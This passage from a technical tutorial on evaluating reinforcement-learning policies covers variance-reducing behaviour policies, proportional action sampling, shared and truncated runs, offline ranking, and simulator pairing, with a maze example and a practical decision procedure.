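If every return is 0 or 1, M is the probability of success, and the rule is the one Douglas and colleagues derived for single decisions. Suppose the maze agent turns east or west at a fork with equal probability, and gets out 50% of the time after turning east but only 10% of the time after turning west. Under the rule, it turns east 69% of the time. Reaching a standard error of 0.02 then takes 430 episodes instead of 525. The episodes are also shorter, because more of them succeed, so the test takes seven days instead of nine.

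A poor log makes this test less efficient but doesn't bias it, provided the behaviour policy still tries every action that matters. This is because the estimate comes from fresh live episodes with known action probabilities. When fitted Q evaluation (FQE) is used alone, a poor log can bias the estimate.

Squaring the return makes a large loss count the same as an equally large gain, which can make these methods dangerous. Suppose the target policy takes a harmful action 1% of the time, with a return of −100, and otherwise gets a return of 1. Following the rule would mean taking the harmful action in about half of the live runs.

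Randomness in the environment also limits the benefit. In a version of mountain car that Hanna and colleagues mention, rewards are sometimes multiplied by 1,000 whatever the agent does, so no choice of actions can reduce that variance. A deterministic target has no randomness in its choices to exploit. The live environment may also differ from the one in the log, and *Robust Data-Collection Policy Learning for Low-Variance Online Policy Evaluation* (2026) designs behaviour policies that are less sensitive to such differences.

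### Keeping the agent's choices in proportion

Suppose the maze agent turns east at a fork 30% of the time, and escapes if and only if it turns east. Ten ordinary live runs could easily produce one success or five. A tester who makes the agent turn east in exactly three of the ten runs gets the correct 30% success rate without importance weights.

*Robust On-Policy Sampling for Data-Efficient Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) turns this idea into a general method. At each step, the method favours actions that have occurred less often than the target policy would choose them, and the estimate is the plain average return. In the method's idealised form, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the observed and intended action frequencies in a state shrinks as 1/m² after m visits, instead of 1/m.

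The method can also supplement an old log. Zhong and colleagues started with 100 episodes from a slightly different policy and collected the missing actions until the combined data resembled the target policy's own. The average over the combined data eventually had a lower error than a live test that started from scratch, even when the 100 old episodes were included in the method's episode count.

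The gains were smaller on harder tasks. Liu and colleagues compared their log-based method with the other two on simulated robots and balancing tasks. The table shows how many episodes each method needed to match the accuracy of 100 ordinary live episodes.

| Task | Behaviour policy learned from a log | Search during the test | Actions kept in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 81 | 91 | 103 |
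| Hopper | 54 | 89 | 100 |
| Inverted double pendulum | 72 | 103 | 99 |
| Inverted pendulum | 35 | 95 | 90 |
| Walker | 70 | 92 | 91 |

The log-based method had an advantage because the table doesn't count the logged data. The other two methods also need access to the agent's internal parameters, so neither can test an agent that is available only through an interface.

### Sharing live runs between policies

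Testing policies one by one can take a long time even in simulation. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Efficient Multi-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, note that a simulator of data-centre cooling can take ten seconds per step. At that speed, the maze test would take 46 days for one policy and well over a year for ten.

They evaluate all the policies with one set of runs, from a behaviour policy that picks actions in proportion to

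√( Σₖ πₖ(a | s)² · Mₖ(s, a) )

where πₖ is the k-th target policy and Mₖ is its expected squared return, again learned from a log. Importance weights then turn the same episodes into a separate unbiased estimate for each policy.

In two grid tasks with ten target policies, 126 and 131 episodes shared across the policies were as accurate as 1,000 ordinary episodes, 100 for each policy. Pooling the ten policies' own live runs and reweighting them took 1,264 and 1,568 episodes to reach the same accuracy, more than not sharing at all. The policies came from the training of agents and were probably fairly similar. The guarantee requires this similarity, which a tester can check approximately on the log before starting any live runs.

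### Running only some episodes to the limit

Time-outs account for 92% of the steps in the maze test, so stopping some runs early is an obvious way to save time. The estimator of Poiani and colleagues described earlier allows this without bias, provided that the planned lengths don't depend on the results. *Truncating Trajectories in Monte Carlo Policy Evaluation* gives its exact variance for lengths fixed in advance:

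Var(V̂) = Σₜ fₜ / nₜ, where fₜ = γ²ᵗ Var(Rₜ) + 2 Σᵤ γᵗ⁺ᵘ Cov(Rₜ, Rᵤ)

Here nₜ is the number of runs planned to reach step t, and the second sum is over later steps u. More runs should cover the steps where fₜ is large.

Suppose 27% of maze runs succeed within 500 steps and another 3% succeed later, at step 700 on average. The first 500 steps contribute 0.181 to the variance per run, and later steps only 0.029. The plan that needs the fewest steps for a standard error of 0.02 is to start 623 runs and let 266 of them, chosen in advance, continue past step 500. This takes about 346,000 steps, or eight days instead of 9.2. Stopping runs that look unlikely to succeed would save more time but would bias the estimate if any of them might still have succeeded.

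The saving can be larger with discounting. With γ = 0.99 and a limit of 1,000 steps, Poiani and colleagues' schedule reduces the number of steps needed to guarantee a given accuracy by a factor of about ten, ignoring constants. But if the only reward comes on the last possible step, every run should go to the limit.

A tester who doesn't know when the rewards will arrive can work in batches, using the results so far to choose how long the next runs should be. In a navigation task with its reward near the end, this method did as well as full-length runs and better than a schedule based only on the discount factor. In a control task where most of the uncertainty came early, it beat both. Because the run lengths depend on earlier rewards, the estimate is no longer exactly unbiased, but it still approaches the true value as the budget grows.

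### Ranking offline and testing the leaders live

An evaluator can combine the two approaches by ranking the candidates offline and testing only the leaders live. The four maze policies from earlier have success rates from 0.30 to 0.42. With a budget of 2,100 live episodes, testing all four for 525 episodes each identifies the best one about 90% of the time. Testing only the top two from the offline ranking, for 1,050 episodes each, raises this to 97% if the best policy is one of them.

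The ranking is therefore worth using only if it keeps the best policy at least 93% of the time, which is hard when the policies are this similar. Offline ranking is more useful for removing clearly bad candidates from a long list, since a mistake near the top lowers the success rate by only a few points.

### Correcting a simulator with paired live runs

Live runs can also remove a simulator's bias. The tester runs the agent n times live, and repeats each run in the simulator from the same starting state. If Xᵢ is the live return, Yᵢ is the simulated return and Ȳ is the average of a much larger number of simulated runs, the corrected estimate is

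V̂ = Ȳ + (1/n) Σᵢ (Xᵢ − Yᵢ)

The simulator's average cancels, so the estimate is unbiased however wrong the simulator is. If the starting states in the two sets of simulated runs come from the same distribution, the only question is whether the correction is less noisy than the live average alone. Suppose the live and simulated returns both have variance σ² and their correlation is ρ. With so many simulated runs that Ȳ has almost no error, the variance is

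Var(V̂) = (σ² + σ² − 2ρσ²)/n = 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n

Live runs alone have a variance of σ²/n, so pairing helps only if 2(1 − ρ) is less than 1, which means ρ must be above 0.5.

When each run either succeeds or fails, the same condition is easier to state as how often the outcomes of paired runs disagree. If both success rates are 30%, paired runs must disagree less than 21% of the time. If they disagree 10% of the time, 250 live runs would replace 525.

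A badly biased simulator can make the estimate less precise than live runs alone. The earlier simulator that let the agent through a wall turned 55% of the failures into successes. Even if it reproduced every real success, the paired estimate would have a variance of 0.237 per live run, compared with 0.21 for the live average.

Multiplying the simulated returns by a coefficient c avoids this problem:

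V̂ = cȲ + (1/n) Σᵢ (Xᵢ − cYᵢ)

When the variances are equal, the best coefficient is c = ρ, which gives a variance of σ²(1 − ρ²)/n. This is never higher than the variance of the live average. The table shows the number of live maze runs needed for a standard error of 0.02.

| Correlation | Coefficient of 1 | Best coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 840 | 504 |
| 0.5 | 525 | 394 |
| 0.7 | 315 | 268 |
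| 0.9 | 105 | 100 |

Estimating the coefficient from the same live runs adds a small bias, which a separate pilot test avoids. Runs used to train the simulator also can't be used to correct it, because the simulator will fit them better than it fits new runs.

Pairing depends on how well the simulator predicts the individual runs of one policy. The correlations of about 0.87 in the robot studies don't measure this, because they were computed from average success rates across different policies or tasks. A simulator could rank 18 policies perfectly and still be unable to predict which of a policy's attempts will fail.

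A learned value function can reduce the noise without any simulated runs. Hanna and colleagues describe an estimator that replaces each live return with

Σₜ γᵗ (Rₜ − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ) + V̂(sₜ))

where Q̂ and V̂(s) are learned values, as in the doubly robust estimator. This subtracts the luck in the agent's own choices. For the agent that turns east 30% of the time and then always gets out, an accurate Q̂ turns every live return into exactly 0.3. As before, an inaccurate Q̂ causes no bias if it comes from other episodes. On a ten-by-ten grid with random movements, adding a search for a better behaviour policy lowered the mean squared error by a further 57%.

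### Deciding what to run

The following procedure puts the cheap checks first.

1. Decide whether the aim is a value, a ranking or a single winner, and how large an error would change the decision. Then work out the cost of a live test. If that cost is acceptable and the runs are safe, there is no need for an offline estimate.
2. Otherwise, run about 20 live episodes if they can't do serious harm. For the maze agent, this takes a little over eight hours and gives a rough success rate and share of time-outs.
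3. Use those episodes to check coverage by looking for their states and actions in the log. If all 20 stay within it, the share of the agent's episodes that leave it is below 14% with 95% confidence. If many leave it, spend the budget on live runs or a better log.
4. If coverage is good, consider the horizon. Divide the number of logged episodes by the expected squared weight. If the result is larger than the number of live episodes required, importance sampling is a reasonable choice. If not, use FQE or visitation ratios when the state contains everything relevant, and a simulator when the agent has a memory.
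5. Look at the time-outs. If the log's limit is shorter than the limit of interest, only longer live runs can show what happens in between. If the limits agree but most runs time out, self-normalised weights are unreliable, and mixed lengths can make live testing cheaper.
6. Match the live runs to the aim. To pick a winner from a long list, remove the weakest candidates offline and test the rest. To measure a value, use the live average, and pair it with a simulator if the pilot runs show a high enough correlation. Check any estimate that still rests on the log alone for the warning signs described earlier.

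When the maze agent's log comes from a random policy, the procedure ends at the third step. The successful pilot runs pass through squares that the random policy never reached, so the budget should go to live runs.

The log from the older agent that makes 2% of its moves at random is more promising. If the new agent is deterministic and makes the same 200 moves as the older one whenever it succeeds, matching the precision of the nine-day test takes about 15,000 logged episodes. If the two agents disagree about one of those moves, matching it takes about three million episodes.
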